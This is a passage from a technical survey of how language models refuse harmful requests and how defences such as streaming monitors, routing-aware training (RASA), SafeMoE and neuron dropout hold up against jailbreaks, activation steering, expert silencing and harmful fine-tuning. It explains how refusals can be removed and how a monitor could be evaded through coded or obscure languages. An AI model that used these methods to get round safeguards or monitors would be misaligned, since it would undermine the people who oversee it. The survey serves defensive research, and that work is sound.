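All these rules aim to keep correct answers to questions with a known solution. A refusal may depend on reasoning differently. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, cut the reasoning of four models after 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of its length and sampled eight final answers from each point. If a share $q$ of those answers were refusals, they measured the disagreement as

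$$4q(1-q)$$

This measure is 0 when all eight answers agree, 0.44 when one differs, and 1 when they split evenly. After 20% of the reasoning, the average was already below 0.2 for every model. This shows that answers from the same point agree with one another, not that they match the answer after full reasoning. But Ri and colleagues also compared the models with reasoning on and off, and 70% to 97% of requests had the same outcome.

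In the remaining cases, reasoning moved each model towards one kind of error instead of reducing both. With reasoning on, Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think and Phi-4-Reasoning complied more often, so they made fewer mistaken refusals but gave more harmful answers. GPT-OSS-20B complied less often, so it gave fewer harmful answers but made more mistaken refusals. A linear probe also predicted the final outcome with a balanced accuracy of 76% to 88% from the first token of the reasoning, before the model had written any visible thoughts.

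Ending the reasoning early seems unlikely to remove most refusals in these models, and equally unlikely to create many. It is therefore a weak safety control but a fairly safe way to save money. The requests came from harder safety benchmarks, and the results may differ for long tasks whose harmful purpose becomes clear only gradually.

Other comparisons are less consistent. *SafeChain* (2025) found that the reasoning models in DeepSeek's R1 family became safer when they skipped, shortened or lengthened their reasoning, and that skipping it worked best. *SafeRBench* (2025) compared Qwen3 models of different sizes and found that reasoning increased risk in the smallest and largest models but reduced it in mid-sized ones. A developer would have to test each model separately.

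Reasoning can also protect a refusal from changes to the model's activations. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) used content steering to reverse refusals in an 8-billion-parameter distilled DeepSeek model. Steering succeeded in 39% of cases when the original reasoning stayed in place and in 70% when they removed it. The written reasoning appears to carry part of the decision even when steering has altered the activations. Cutting reasoning short might therefore make a model easier to manipulate for someone who has its weights, but this result comes from one small model with its reasoning removed entirely.

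Yin and colleagues found that in poorly aligned models, certain attention heads suppress refusal at the markers that close the reasoning. Stopping the reasoning early inserts the same markers, but whether refusal also drops at a forced stop is an open question.

A lower attack success rate after a cut in computation can also be misleading. In *On the Efficiency-Safety Dilemma in Large Reasoning Models*, Yang, Cao and colleagues (2026) compressed reasoning models to save memory. The apparent safety gains came mostly from failed attempts to answer rather than from refusals.

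### Stopping harmful output as it appears

A different approach lets the model compute normally and stops generation only when a monitor detects that the output is becoming harmful. This combines content and control, since the monitor evaluates what the output means and ending generation is a control action.

*From Judgment to Interference* (2025) describes one such design, the Streaming Content Monitor. It runs alongside the model and scores each new token for its contribution to a harmful response, based on the prompt and the response so far. Once it has flagged $k$ tokens as harmful, it stops the response.

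A larger $k$ reduces false alarms but lets more harmful text through before the monitor acts, which matters if the dangerous part is a single line. Suppose the monitor wrongly flags one harmless token in a thousand, and its errors are independent. It would then stop 63% of harmless 1,000-token answers with $k = 1$, but only about 0.4% with $k = 5$. The true rate for $k = 5$ would be higher because real errors cluster. For example, a passage about medieval poisons contains many suspicious words close together.

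Monitors can also use the model's internal states. Kelp, a streaming safeguard that *ROM* (2026) cites as related work, detects risk from the model's latent dynamics. Developers also use output monitors in practice. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it described real-time classifiers that check inputs and outputs and block a narrow range of content about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

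An external monitor has an advantage over the gate heads and refusal directions inside a model because it doesn't depend on the model refusing. If a jailbreak suppresses the refusal, the model still has to produce harmful text, which the monitor can check. An adaptive adversary would have to suppress the refusal and also evade the monitor, for example by getting the model to answer in a code or an obscure language that the monitor handles badly.

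A monitor on internal states might help in the looped models, where an operator could use the probe's reading after one loop to block a request or to run the remaining loops. Azizi and colleagues did not test blocking, which would be difficult if harmful requests were rare. Suppose the probe caught 90% of harmful requests and flagged 9% of harmless ones, which is roughly what its accuracy allows. If 10 requests in 10,000 were harmful, it would catch nine of them and raise about 900 false alarms. Running the remaining loops on those 900 harmless requests would do much less harm than refusing them.

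## Training the router or repairing the experts

Most of the interventions described so far act while a model runs, so anyone who runs the weights without them gets the original model. Safety training changes the weights themselves. In a mixture-of-experts model, it can reduce harmful answers by changing the experts that produce them, or by leaving those experts unchanged and training the router to send harmful requests to experts that already refuse. An ordinary safety test can't distinguish these two changes. If only the router has changed, the unsafe experts are still there, and a prompt that reaches them may still get a harmful answer.

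Liang and colleagues, who found gains of only two to four replies in 100 when they retested SteerMoE, call this rerouting an "alignment shortcut". They designed RASA (routing-aware safety alignment) to prevent it.

### How RASA works

RASA starts from pairs of prompts that make the same harmful request. The model refuses the plain version and answers the jailbreak version. Liang and colleagues recheck the pairs in every round and discard any that no longer fit. For expert $e$ in layer $\ell$ they compute

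$$\Delta_{\ell,e} = P(\text{active} \mid \text{jailbreak}) - P(\text{active} \mid \text{plain})$$

An expert that runs on 40% of the jailbreak inputs and 15% of the plain ones scores 0.25. SAFEx looks for experts that models use less under jailbreaks, while RASA looks for experts that models use more.

With the router frozen, RASA trains only the highest-scoring experts, nominally 10% to 15% of each layer, to refuse the jailbreak prompts. The safety loss can't fall through rerouting at this stage, because the router's weights can't change. RASA then freezes the experts and trains the router to minimise

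$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{router}} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \mathrm{KL}\left(\bar p^{(\ell)}_{\text{plain}},\; \bar p^{(\ell)}_{\text{jailbreak}}\right)$$

where $L$ is the number of layers and $\bar p$ is the router's average probability for each expert over a batch of prompts. This pulls routing on jailbreak prompts towards routing on the refused ones. It only matches averages, so individual prompts can still take unusual routes. The two steps alternate for three rounds. On OLMoE, that took about 12 minutes on four H100 processors, after about 20 minutes to find the experts.

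### Putting the original routes back

Liang and colleagues tested how much ordinary safety training depends on rerouting. They recorded which experts the original OLMoE used in each layer while reading jailbreak prompts, then forced the retrained models to use those same experts while reading the prompts. The retrained models used their own routing to write their replies. If training had repaired the experts, the models should have stayed safe.

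The table gives the share of harmless replies for three kinds of jailbreak. "Ordinary fine-tuning" means safety training that updates every weight in the model.

| Jailbreak | Original model | Ordinary fine-tuning: own routes → original routes | RASA: own routes → original routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered characters | 0.47 | 0.99 → 0.61 | 1.00 → 0.94 |
| Nested stories | 0.10 | 1.00 → 0.54 | 1.00 → 0.96 |
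| Persuasion | 0.24 | 1.00 → 0.55 | 1.00 → 0.96 |

Ordinary fine-tuning lost between 51% and 73% of its safety gain, and RASA lost between 4% and 11%. Both fine-tuned versions stayed safer than the original model, so ordinary fine-tuning had repaired some experts too. RASA's losses are about as small as the effect of changing the judge. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored RASA's replies instead of GPT-4o-mini, the share judged harmless fell by 0.04 or 0.05. On Mixtral, ordinary fine-tuning lost about 0.4 under the same test.

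The comparison favours RASA somewhat. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the router and the experts together, so restoring the old routes creates a combination that never occurred in training. RASA trains its experts with the router frozen, on routes close to the original ones. But such a mismatch would more likely produce broken text than useful harmful answers, so it probably explains only part of the drop.

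Neither method changed the routing much. The KL divergence from the original routing was 0.022 to 0.054 after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.004 to 0.006 after RASA. Ordinary fine-tuning reduced the use of the experts RASA had selected by only 15% to 18%. So a small average change in routing can account for much of a model's apparent safety, and a monitor designed to detect large changes would miss it.

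### Do the selected experts matter?

Liang and colleagues also restored the selected experts' original weights in the RASA model, and the harmless share fell from 1.00 to 0.31. Restoring an equal number of random experts left it at 0.92, but this control is weak because RASA had trained only about a quarter of OLMoE's experts over all batches. Most of the random experts therefore still had their original weights, and restoring them changed nothing.

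In the reverse test, copying the repaired experts into the original model, with its original router, raised the harmless share from 0.10 to 0.74. Repaired experts can therefore provide most of the safety gain without any change to the router.

Ablations of the training method support the same conclusion. Each version of OLMoE was tested on the kind of jailbreak used in its training. The last column shows refusals of harmless requests that sound risky, first for the version trained on altered characters and then for the one trained on nested stories.

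| What training changed | Altered characters | Nested stories | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.47 | 0.10 | 17% |
| Router only | 0.18 | 0.08 | 17%, 10% |
| Selected experts only | 1.00 | 0.90 | 24%, 14% |
| Selected experts and router (RASA) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 12%, 12% |
| Random experts and router | 1.00 | 1.00 | 34%, 84% |
| All weights | 0.99 | 1.00 | 72%, 100% |

Training the experts alone gave nearly the full benefit, while training the router alone didn't help. Against attacks that used altered characters, router training even made the model less safe. But training randomly chosen experts worked just as well against the jailbreaks, so careful selection mainly limits over-refusal, which a test that counted only harmful answers would miss.

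The ordinary fine-tuning in the bottom row was also crude. After training on nested stories, that model refused every harmless request in the test and solved only 1% of a set of school maths problems, compared with 64% for RASA. A gentler version, with harmless examples mixed in, might depend less on rerouting, but nobody has run the restoration test on one.

### How far RASA's protection extends

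Liang and colleagues also built an adaptive adversary with full access to the model and knowledge of RASA's design. It succeeded 85% of the time against the original OLMoE, 60% after ordinary fine-tuning and 12% after RASA. This is good evidence that the repair works, but it comes from one type of attack on one small model of about 7 billion parameters.

The near-perfect scores also depend on training against the kinds of jailbreak used in the test. Qwen3-30B-A3B trained only on persuasion gave harmless replies to all the persuasion prompts, but to none of those with altered characters and only 6% of those with nested stories. Training on all three kinds raised its score to 1.00 on each. OLMoE trained on all three scored 0.99, 0.97 and 0.87 on a separate set of harmful requests, but those requests used the same three kinds of jailbreak.

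Multi-turn jailbreaks were harder to defend against. Training on successful ones raised the harmless share on recorded conversations from 0.18 to 0.68 for OLMoE and from 0.06 to 0.76 for Qwen3. Against an attacker that adapted its messages during the conversation, ordinary RASA reached a harmless share of only 0.20 on OLMoE. A version that selected experts using the whole conversation reached 0.45 to 0.55, so about half of these attacks still worked.

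Mixed training also increased refusals of harmless requests, from 5% to 24% in Qwen3 and from 17% to 24% in OLMoE. The increase in Qwen3 would be hard to accept for a developer whose users often ask about sensitive subjects.

### Keeping the routes in place

Preserving a model's routes can stop it from becoming less safe, even if changing them is a poor way to make it safer. In *Defending MoE LLMs against Harmful Fine-Tuning via Safety Routing Alignment*, Kim, Song and colleagues (2025) studied services that let customers fine-tune a model on their own data, which can include harmful examples, deliberately or not. When trained on such examples, the model's routing of harmful requests drifted from the original, and the drift correlated strongly with the share of harmful answers. Harmless training data also caused some drift, but less.

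Their method, SafeMoE, penalises this drift. It takes 100 harmful instructions and, at the last token of each, compares the original router scores $z^{(0)}$ with the current scores $z$:

$$\mathrm{KL}\left(\mathrm{softmax}(z^{(0)}/\tau),\; \mathrm{softmax}(z/\tau)\right)$$

A smaller temperature $\tau$ concentrates the penalty on the experts with the highest scores. By default, the method applies the penalty once per pass through the training data, which added 2.1% to OLMoE's training time.

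In the main tests, the training data combined 5,000 examples of an ordinary task with 500 harmful ones. When the task was summarizing dialogue, OLMoE gave harmful answers to 62% of test requests after normal fine-tuning and 5% with SafeMoE. When the task was database queries, the figures were 64% and 17%. Five larger models trained on only the 500 harmful examples gave harmful answers to between 67% and 84% of requests after normal fine-tuning, and between 2% and 8% with SafeMoE. SafeMoE lowered accuracy on the ordinary tasks by at most about one point.

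In most of these runs, the penalty preserved some represented content as well as the routes, so it was not purely a control-pathway defence. These runs trained only small updates to the attention matrices and left the router and expert weights unchanged. Routing drifted because the vectors reaching the router had changed. With a fixed router, keeping its scores in place also keeps in place the part of each vector that determines those scores. It is therefore unclear from the results whether preserving the routes or the content kept the models safe. A run that trained all of OLMoE's weights gave a similar result, with harmful answers down from 58% to 2%.

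SafeMoE did little against jailbreaks in Liang and colleagues' tests, raising OLMoE's share of harmless responses by 0.06 to 0.08 and Qwen3's by 0.04 to 0.08. This is unsurprising because SafeMoE tries to preserve the original model's routing, and the original model already answered most of these prompts. It also works only if whoever trains the model chooses to use it, and someone who downloads the weights can leave the penalty out.

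The two methods also point to different layers of OLMoE. Between 86% and 96% of the experts that RASA trained were in the first four of the model's 16 layers, although every layer nominally had a share. Kim and colleagues found the largest drift in the upper layers, and penalising only the upper eight worked about as well as penalising all of them. One explanation is that a jailbreak changes the wording of a request, which early layers process first, whereas the effects of fine-tuning build up through the network. If so, RASA may select experts partly for their response to unusual wording rather than to harm.

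### Spreading refusal across heads and neurons

In a dense model, a developer can instead train refusal so that it doesn't depend on a few components. Huang and colleagues found that silencing a moderate number of attention heads led to many more harmful answers, so they retrained four models with attention-head dropout. While training each model to refuse 256 harmful instructions, they turned each head off with a 50% chance and doubled the output of the remaining heads to keep the average size the same. Because the set of active heads kept changing, the model couldn't reduce its training loss by relying on a few of them. They also trained on harmless examples without dropout, giving them four times the weight of the harmful ones.

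In Llama-2, Llama-3 and Qwen, harmful answers under four jailbreak methods fell from 38–100% to 0–2%. Qwen-2 improved less evenly, with 21% harmful answers under one attack and 8% under another. When Huang and colleagues silenced heads again, harmful answers increased much more slowly than before. General benchmark scores fell by at most 2.5 points, and over-refusal rose or fell by a similar amount. Over-refusal was already high, however, with Llama-2 refusing about 80% of a difficult set of harmless requests both before and after.

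These comparisons are with the original models, so they don't separate the effect of dropout from that of the additional safety training. Xie, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Neuron of Failure*, give a better idea of how much each contributes, although they studied feed-forward neurons rather than heads. They ranked neurons by how much silencing each one should weaken a refusal, kept the top 8,000 off throughout training and randomly switched off 15% of the rest. All the neurons are active again in the finished model, so it needs no extra computation to run.

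They then silenced the neurons most important to refusal in the finished model. Under this test, the original Qwen2.5-7B gave harmful answers to 279 of 313 requests, and the retrained model did so for nine. But models trained without one or both kinds of silencing still gave only 21 to 38 harmful answers. Most of the improvement therefore came from the safety training itself, and redundancy accounted for a smaller part.

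A list of important neurons can also become outdated as training moves refusal elsewhere. In *NeuronGuard*, Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026) update their list every 200 steps and train the model to refuse with the current safety neurons switched off. Attacks that silenced neurons in the finished Llama-3.1-8B then succeeded 4% of the time, compared with 29% when the list was fixed and 89% without the defence. The paper also reports near-zero success for attackers who knew the defence and targeted its neurons. The defence usually lowered accuracy on the task the model was learning by one to four points, but it lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on school maths by seven.

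### Editing a small part of the weights

Circuit-guided weight editing, by contrast, confines the change to a small part of the model. Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *C-ΔΘ Circuit Restricted Weight Arithmetic for Selective Refusal*, wanted models to refuse one category of request, such as legal advice, without refusing harmless ones. They gradually changed a model's internal activations from those on a harmless prompt to those on a matched harmful one, and estimated how much each feed-forward component contributed to refusal along the way. The highest-ranked components in each layer form the circuit, which typically contains less than 5% of the weights.

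They then trained two copies of the model, changing only those weights. One copy learned to refuse harmful prompts ($\theta^{+}$) and the other learned to comply with them ($\theta^{-}$). The edited model is

$$\theta' = \theta_0 + \alpha\,(\theta^{+} - \theta^{-})$$

where $\theta_0$ is the original model and $\alpha$ sets the strength. Subtracting one copy from the other removes changes common to both, such as adjustments to the style of the prompts.

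Restricting the edit limited side effects. For requests about crime, the edited Llama-3.2-3B refused 80.4% of harmful requests and 1.8% of harmless ones. With the same kind of weight arithmetic but no restriction, it refused 80.8% and 37.4%. Across all six models and five categories, over-refusal stayed between 1.0% and 10.6%. Refusal of harmful requests varied much more, from 24% to 94%, and was lowest for legal and health advice. The edited model runs at normal speed, but the crime edit lowered Llama-3.2-3B's MMLU score by six points. Edits for other categories lowered scores by at most about two points.

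It is less clear that the method finds the parts responsible for refusal. Kasliwal and colleagues repeated the edit using the lowest-ranked components. Each cell gives the share of harmful requests refused, then the share of harmless ones:

| Model and category | Highest-ranked components | Lowest-ranked components |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B, crime | 88%, 1% | 91%, 13% |
| Gemma-3-4B, hate | 86%, 1% | 89%, 2% |
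| Gemma-3-4B, legal advice | 24%, 3% | 82%, 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, crime | 80%, 2% | 91%, 24% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, sexual content | 52%, 6% | 13%, 1% |

Editing the lowest-ranked components had little effect for sexual content in Llama, but in the other four rows it produced more refusals than editing the circuit did. This suggests that the ranking did not isolate the source of refusal. As with RASA's random experts, the choice of components mattered more for over-refusal than for refusal. The edits were also not fully specific to a category. On another set of requests, Gemma's crime edit raised the refusal rate for legal advice from 20% to 80%.

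There is evidence that circuit-guided editing is selective, but almost none that it is robust. All these results come from a single training run per setting, and none involves jailbreaks. Kasliwal and colleagues warn that the gains may not survive adaptive prompting.

### Why spreading and localising conflict

Localising a safeguard makes it easier to inspect and to change without disturbing the rest of the model, but also easier to remove. The RASA model lost most of its protection when a fraction of the experts were restored to their old weights, and an attacker with a precise map of a refusal circuit knows where to look. For this reason, Kasliwal and colleagues suggest considering restricting the release of such maps.

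Redundancy makes removal harder because an attacker has to disable several components instead of one. Suppose that any of five components can trigger a refusal, and that an attacker has an 80% chance of disabling each, independently. The chance of disabling all five is $0.8^5$, or about 33%. But a developer who wants to stop mistaken refusals in one category then has to correct five components, each of which may also serve other functions. Training for redundancy also changes much of the model. Xie and colleagues updated about 75% of the model's parameters, compared with under 5% for a circuit edit.

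Gao and colleagues' formal guarantee for NeuronGuard doesn't describe this kind of redundancy. It assumes that an attacker needs to exploit only one of $s$ safety neurons. If each attempt works with probability $\alpha$, the attack succeeds with probability $1-(1-\alpha)^s$, which for $\alpha = 0.1$ is 41% with five neurons and 65% with ten. Under this assumption, spreading safety over more neurons would make the model easier to attack. The paper's experiments support the method better than the theorem does.

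Redundant components can also fail together. If all five in the example write along the same refusal direction, removing that direction disables them all. Xie and colleagues tested this on two models. With the refusal direction removed, their training reduced harmful answers from 133 to 17 out of 313 in Llama-3.2-3B, but only from 299 to 289 in Qwen2.5-7B, although the same Qwen model had withstood the silencing of its neurons. Its refusal was spread over many neurons but still depended on a single direction.

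*Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) addresses that weakness by removing the refusal direction at random during training, so the model has to refuse without it. Removing it too rarely left the model undertrained against attacks, and removing it too often caused over-refusal.

The better choice depends on what an attacker can access. Users of a hosted model can't edit its experts or remove a direction, so a concentrated repair like RASA's is less exposed, provided prompts can't route around it. Once the weights are public, redundancy matters more, but it has to cover the represented content as well as the components. Further training is a separate threat, and silencing parts of a finished model doesn't test for it. Kim and colleagues needed only 500 harmful examples to undo most of a model's refusals.

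## Routing and content interventions tested in the same models

Separate papers use different models, prompts and judges, so comparing their figures can't establish which kind of intervention has the larger effect. A few studies test several interventions in the same model. The broadest of these for dense models is by Guardieiro and colleagues, who found that attention boosting outperformed content steering on Llama-3-8B, although a plain written instruction alone produced most of the effect. Most comparisons that measure refusal use mixture-of-experts models.

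### How much of the refusal signal comes from experts

Marbut and colleagues used steering to measure where refusal is located in GPT-OSS-20B, Mixtral and OLMoE. In each layer, the experts read the stream $x$ that attention has just updated, and the layer adds their outputs to it. A refusal direction computed from the layer's final output therefore has two parts:

$$v_{\text{layer}} = \Delta x + \Delta\Big(\sum_{e \in T} p_e\,\mathrm{Expert}_e(x)\Big)$$

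Here $\Delta$ is the difference of means between harmful and harmless prompts, and $\Delta x$ contains what attention and earlier layers have written. A direction computed from one expert's output leaves out $\Delta x$, so the gap between the two directions' effects should indicate how much of the refusal signal bypasses the experts.

Each model was tested with no system prompt, with a short instruction to refuse harmful requests, and with longer safety guidelines. Removing the whole-layer direction produced attack success rates of 66% to 94%. Using a single expert's direction instead achieved 78% of that effect on average when the expert could come from any layer, and 54% when it had to come from the layer and token position used for whole-layer steering.

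Those percentages include requests that the models would have answered anyway. Subtracting the unsteered rates lowers the averages to about 73% and 45%. They also hide large differences between models. The table gives the share of requests answered, refused, and neither, averaged over the three system prompts:

| Model | Whole layer | One expert, any layer | One expert, same layer |
|---|---|---|---|
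| GPT-OSS-20B | 81%, 9%, 10% | 58%, 15%, 27% | 38%, 3%, 59% |
| Mixtral | 82%, 9%, 9% | 60%, 4%, 36% | 18%, 48%, 35% |
| OLMoE | 92%, 2%, 5% | 85%, 10%, 6% | 90%, 7%, 3% |

In OLMoE, steering with one expert's direction worked about as well as steering with the whole layer's. In Mixtral, steering with the same-layer expert's direction did not change the share of requests answered, which was already 20% without steering. In GPT-OSS, the same-layer expert's direction left fewer refusals than whole-layer steering did, but more than half of the outputs were neither refusals nor answers, and many of these contained leaked reasoning about the request. GPT-OSS's low attack success rate reflects damaged output more than surviving refusals, so it is weak evidence that the refusal signal bypasses the experts.

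The advantage of choosing from any layer also arises partly because Marbut and colleagues searched many more candidate directions and kept the one that worked best on 25 test prompts. Still, the best layer for whole-layer steering was usually not the layer with the most effective expert, which suggests that several layers contribute to refusal.

### What safety instructions change

The experts' share of the effect fell when the system prompt asked for safe behaviour. Marbut and colleagues also used a second same-layer method, which combined the directions of all active experts. Averaged over both same-layer methods, expert directions produced 76% of the whole-layer effect with no system prompt, 54% with the short instruction and 43% with the longer guidelines.

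Their explanation is that the model has two sources of refusal, one that training stores in the feed-forward experts and one that comes from the instructions in the prompt. Those instructions reach the current token only through attention, which writes into $x$, so a safety instruction would add to the part of the signal that expert directions leave out.

The pattern is clear in GPT-OSS and Mixtral. In OLMoE, the single expert's direction produced at least 95% of the whole-layer effect under every system prompt, but that model barely followed its instructions, answering 52% of harmful requests even under the longer guidelines. Marbut and colleagues did not test the explanation directly, which would require computing a direction from the attention output alone.

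If they are right, a developer who protects only the experts leaves much of the refusal that a system prompt adds unprotected. This matters most for hosted models, whose operators often rely on system prompts.

### Why routing counts are a poor guide

Marbut and colleagues checked whether routing counts like SteerMoE's also find experts with effective steering directions. They recorded how often each expert was the router's top choice on harmful and on harmless prompts, and compared experts with a large difference against randomly chosen ones with a small difference. The average attack success rates were:

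| Model | Chosen by routing counts | Chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 24% | 12% |
| Mixtral | 12% | 19% |
| OLMoE | 34% | 32% |

The counts reliably beat random choice only in GPT-OSS. One likely reason they weren't more reliable is that they measure how often an expert runs, not what it outputs. In GPT-OSS with the longer guidelines, the expert whose direction was most similar to the whole-layer direction ranked 288th by routing difference. Marbut and colleagues also suggest that the counts pick out experts that detect harm rather than those that produce refusals, a distinction Lai and colleagues proposed.

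Neither reason explains why GPT-OSS was the exception. The difference between harmful and harmless routing was concentrated in a few experts in GPT-OSS, less concentrated in OLMoE, and spread widely in Mixtral, which has only eight large experts per layer. The benefit of counting follows the same order, but three models are too few to establish a link.

Even in GPT-OSS, the difference looks concentrated partly because only the router's top choice was counted. Counting all four selected experts made it look much less concentrated. The router gave those four experts 15% of the total probability, compared with 12.5% if it had spread probability evenly over all 32 experts, and the top expert had just 1.1 times the weight of the fourth.

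### Expert switching and content steering in six models

Marbut and colleagues contrast their results with attack success rates of 20% to 40% for routing-based steering. They took those figures from other papers, with other models and test sets, so the comparison is indirect. Zhang and colleagues, who developed the method that restores a model's original routes during steering, ran both kinds of intervention on the same six mixture-of-experts models:

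| Intervention | Harmful requests answered | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.9% | 77.8% |
| Ordinary content steering | 18.7% | 65.7% |
| Silencing safety experts | 32.0% | 50.1% |
| SteerMoE plus a jailbreak prompt | 46.3% | 64.5% |
| Content steering with routes restored | 53.3% | 67.8% |

Here ordinary content steering had a smaller effect than either expert method, the opposite of what the indirect comparison suggests. But the SteerMoE row includes the AIM jailbreak prompt, and the table doesn't separate the prompt's effect from the effect of steering the experts. Every intervention also lowered MMLU accuracy by at least 10 points, while Arditi and colleagues lowered it by at most 1.4 points when they removed the refusal direction from dense models. Some of the apparent control over refusal may therefore come from general damage to the models.

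The two studies differ most on Mixtral. Marbut and colleagues found that whole-layer steering reached 77% to 92% on this model, and concluded that routing did not interfere with it. Zhang and colleagues found that four existing steering methods averaged 9.5%, no better than the unsteered model. Keeping the original routes raised that average to 51.8%.

Both results could be right, because the methods differ. Marbut and colleagues searched for the best layer and token position, then steered at a single layer. Zhang and colleagues' own method edits 20 of Mixtral's 32 layers, and if the ordinary methods also edited that many, they had many more chances to disturb a router. How much routing interferes with content steering probably depends on how many layers are steered.

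### What a forced route can change

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *RASET* that routing mostly follows the topic of a request and that safety behaviour can change while the routes stay almost the same.

"Topic" is a loose description, though. Wang and colleagues prove that a linear router has to give similar scores to similar vectors. Routing therefore depends on whatever makes two vectors similar, including context. In *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026), 86% of the experts that processed the word "bank" differed between passages about rivers and passages about finance. *RouterInterp* (2026) argues that a typical expert handles a collection of small, unrelated groups of inputs rather than one coherent field. Switching off an expert because it often runs on harmful requests could therefore affect subjects unrelated to safety.

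Experiments by Athmaram and colleagues may explain why switching experts changes refusals even if routing mostly follows topic. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the researchers raised the router score of one expert in each of a range of layers without changing the token's vector. When they gave the colon in a Python type annotation the route that colons take in clock times, the share of digits in the output rose from 9% to 79%. With a random route, the share was 2%.

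Routes associated with a topic had a much weaker effect. A route built from Chinese religious words raised the probability of English religious words from 0.12% to 0.83%, seven times the figure for a random route, but the generated text hardly changed.

Athmaram and colleagues think the difference depends on whether an output reinforces itself. Once the model has written a digit, another digit becomes more likely. Forcing the route for only the first four tokens produced 60% digits. Refusals might work the same way, since a reply that opens with an apology usually goes on to decline. If so, a forced route would only need to change the first few words, but nobody has tested this for refusals.

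Selecting an expert may not be enough if its weight is too low. When the religion expert had a nominal weight of 42%, about what a router's top choice normally gets, religious words became 3.5 times as likely as in the unsteered model. When its weight was one eighth, an equal share among eight experts, the effect disappeared. Results also varied between models. The religion route was 3.2 times as effective as a random route in Qwen1.5-MoE, 1.3 times in OLMoE and 0.2 times in DeepSeek-V2-Lite.

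Removing a single expert that the model had selected on its own did not reliably reduce the matching words. The forced routes show that routing can change the output, but not that the model normally depends on any one of those experts.

### What each intervention costs in a multilingual model

Those experiments either weakened refusals or did not involve them. In *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (August 2026), Kompella and Mahajan strengthened refusals in several ways and measured the drawbacks of each. They studied Sarvam-30B, a mixture-of-experts reasoning model for English and the major Indian languages. Multilingual models like this one often refuse a harmful request in English but answer it in another language.

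Sarvam-30B detects harm in every language tested. At layer 11 of 19, the harmfulness directions for English and five Indian languages had an average cosine similarity of 0.90. These directions are useful for control only when they are reapplied during generation. In a single pass, adding the harmfulness direction at layer 10 made refusal words more likely at that layer, but the effect faded over the next few layers and was gone by the output.

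Adding the same direction at every generated token made the model refuse 65% of the harmful requests it had previously answered, and only 4% of harmless ones. A random direction of the same size made it refuse about 13% of those harmful requests. Steering worked well between layers 5 and 10 and much less well after layer 12. A direction taken from the model's refusals, near the output, worked in at most one of five attempts.

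To find what writes the refusal, Kompella and Mahajan estimated each component's effect on the score of the refusal token. In the last layer, the experts pushed strongly towards refusal and attention pushed almost as strongly against it. They then changed these components and measured perplexity on English Wikipedia text:

| Change in the last layer | Answered harmful requests turned into refusals | Perplexity relative to the original |
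|---|---|---|
| Halve the attention output | 54% | 1.09 |
| Quarter the attention output | 37% | 1.92 |
| Double the experts' output | 50% of six requests | 2.16 |
| Triple the shared expert's output | 0% | 23.7 |
| Edit eight attention heads | 3% | 1.01 |
| Silence four attention heads | 0% | 0.94 |

Halving the attention output was effective and had few side effects, and only one of 35 harmless requests drew a refusal. Cutting it further gave fewer refusals but more side effects, so an operator would have to tune this setting carefully. Amplifying the experts had large side effects and degraded the outputs rather than producing clean refusals. Kompella and Mahajan describe the shared expert as a component that changes behaviour with little side effect, but their own figures contradict this.

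The head edits did not raise the refusal rate above the unedited model's 3%. Most of the edited models' outputs reached the length limit before the model had either refused or complied, which weakens this result. Perplexity on English text is also a poor measure of damage in languages such as Hindi or Tamil, where an operator would want the repair. The paper reports no perplexity for content steering, so it is unknown whether steering damaged the model less than halving attention did.

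The study compares the effects of changing different components. It doesn't compare content steering with expert switching, because these changes don't test routing separately from content. Halving the attention output doesn't change that layer's attention patterns, but it does change the vector the layer's router receives, so the router may select different experts. The paper doesn't report whether it did.

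For each language, Kompella and Mahajan listed the ten experts in each layer whose use correlated most with harmful requests. On a scale where 1 means identical lists, the overlap between the English list and the lists for Indian languages was 0.43 in layer 11 and 0.03 in the last layer, about the level expected by chance. Steering late-layer safety experts identified from English prompts would therefore probably target the wrong experts for a request in Bengali.

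Qwen3-30B-A3B, which answered 28% of harmful requests in Indian languages and 7% in English, had the same overall arrangement, with late experts producing the refusal and an attention block opposing it. Damping that block did not raise perplexity, but Kompella and Mahajan do not report how many refusals it recovered. Amplifying the experts raised the refusal rate by 24 points to 59%, after which further amplification did not help. A developer would need to repeat the measurements for each model.

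### Suppressing features along a path

If an intervention targets only one component, harmful content may still reach the output by another route. In *TraceRouter*, Shi, Li and colleagues (ICML, 2026) try to follow that content through several layers and suppress it along the whole path.

Their method starts by finding the earliest layer where attention between a sensitive word and the noun it modifies stands out from other changes in attention. In that layer, a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a long list of mostly inactive features, identifies features that are more active on harmful prompts. Shi and colleagues map those features back to neurons, set the neurons to zero and record how much each later neuron $m$ changes. The score for each later neuron is

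$$\text{FIS}(m) = f(m)\cdot \mu(m)\cdot \Delta(m)$$

where $f$ is how often the neuron is active, $\mu$ its average activation when active, and $\Delta$ its average change after the intervention. The highest-scoring neurons form the path, and the method multiplies their activations by $1-\lambda$.

TraceRouter is a content intervention: it uses attention to choose a starting layer, then changes activations across several layers. Despite its name, it has no router and doesn't change where any head attends.

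On two dense language models, the average share of attacks that failed, over five kinds of jailbreak, was:

| Defence | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2% | 6.6% |
| DeRTa (refusal training) | 83.2% | 62.0% |
| Circuit breakers | 97.4% | 90.6% |
| HumorReject (deflecting with humour) | 98.8% | 96.6% |
| TraceRouter | 99.6% | 98.8% |

Accuracy on a general knowledge test fell by 0.8 points for Llama and 0.5 for Mistral. The gain over no defence is very large, but the lead over HumorReject is only 0.8 and 2.2 points. The language-model tests don't include a refusal rate for harmless requests, which a defence this strong could easily have raised. The paper also doesn't make clear whether the attackers optimised their prompts against the defended models.

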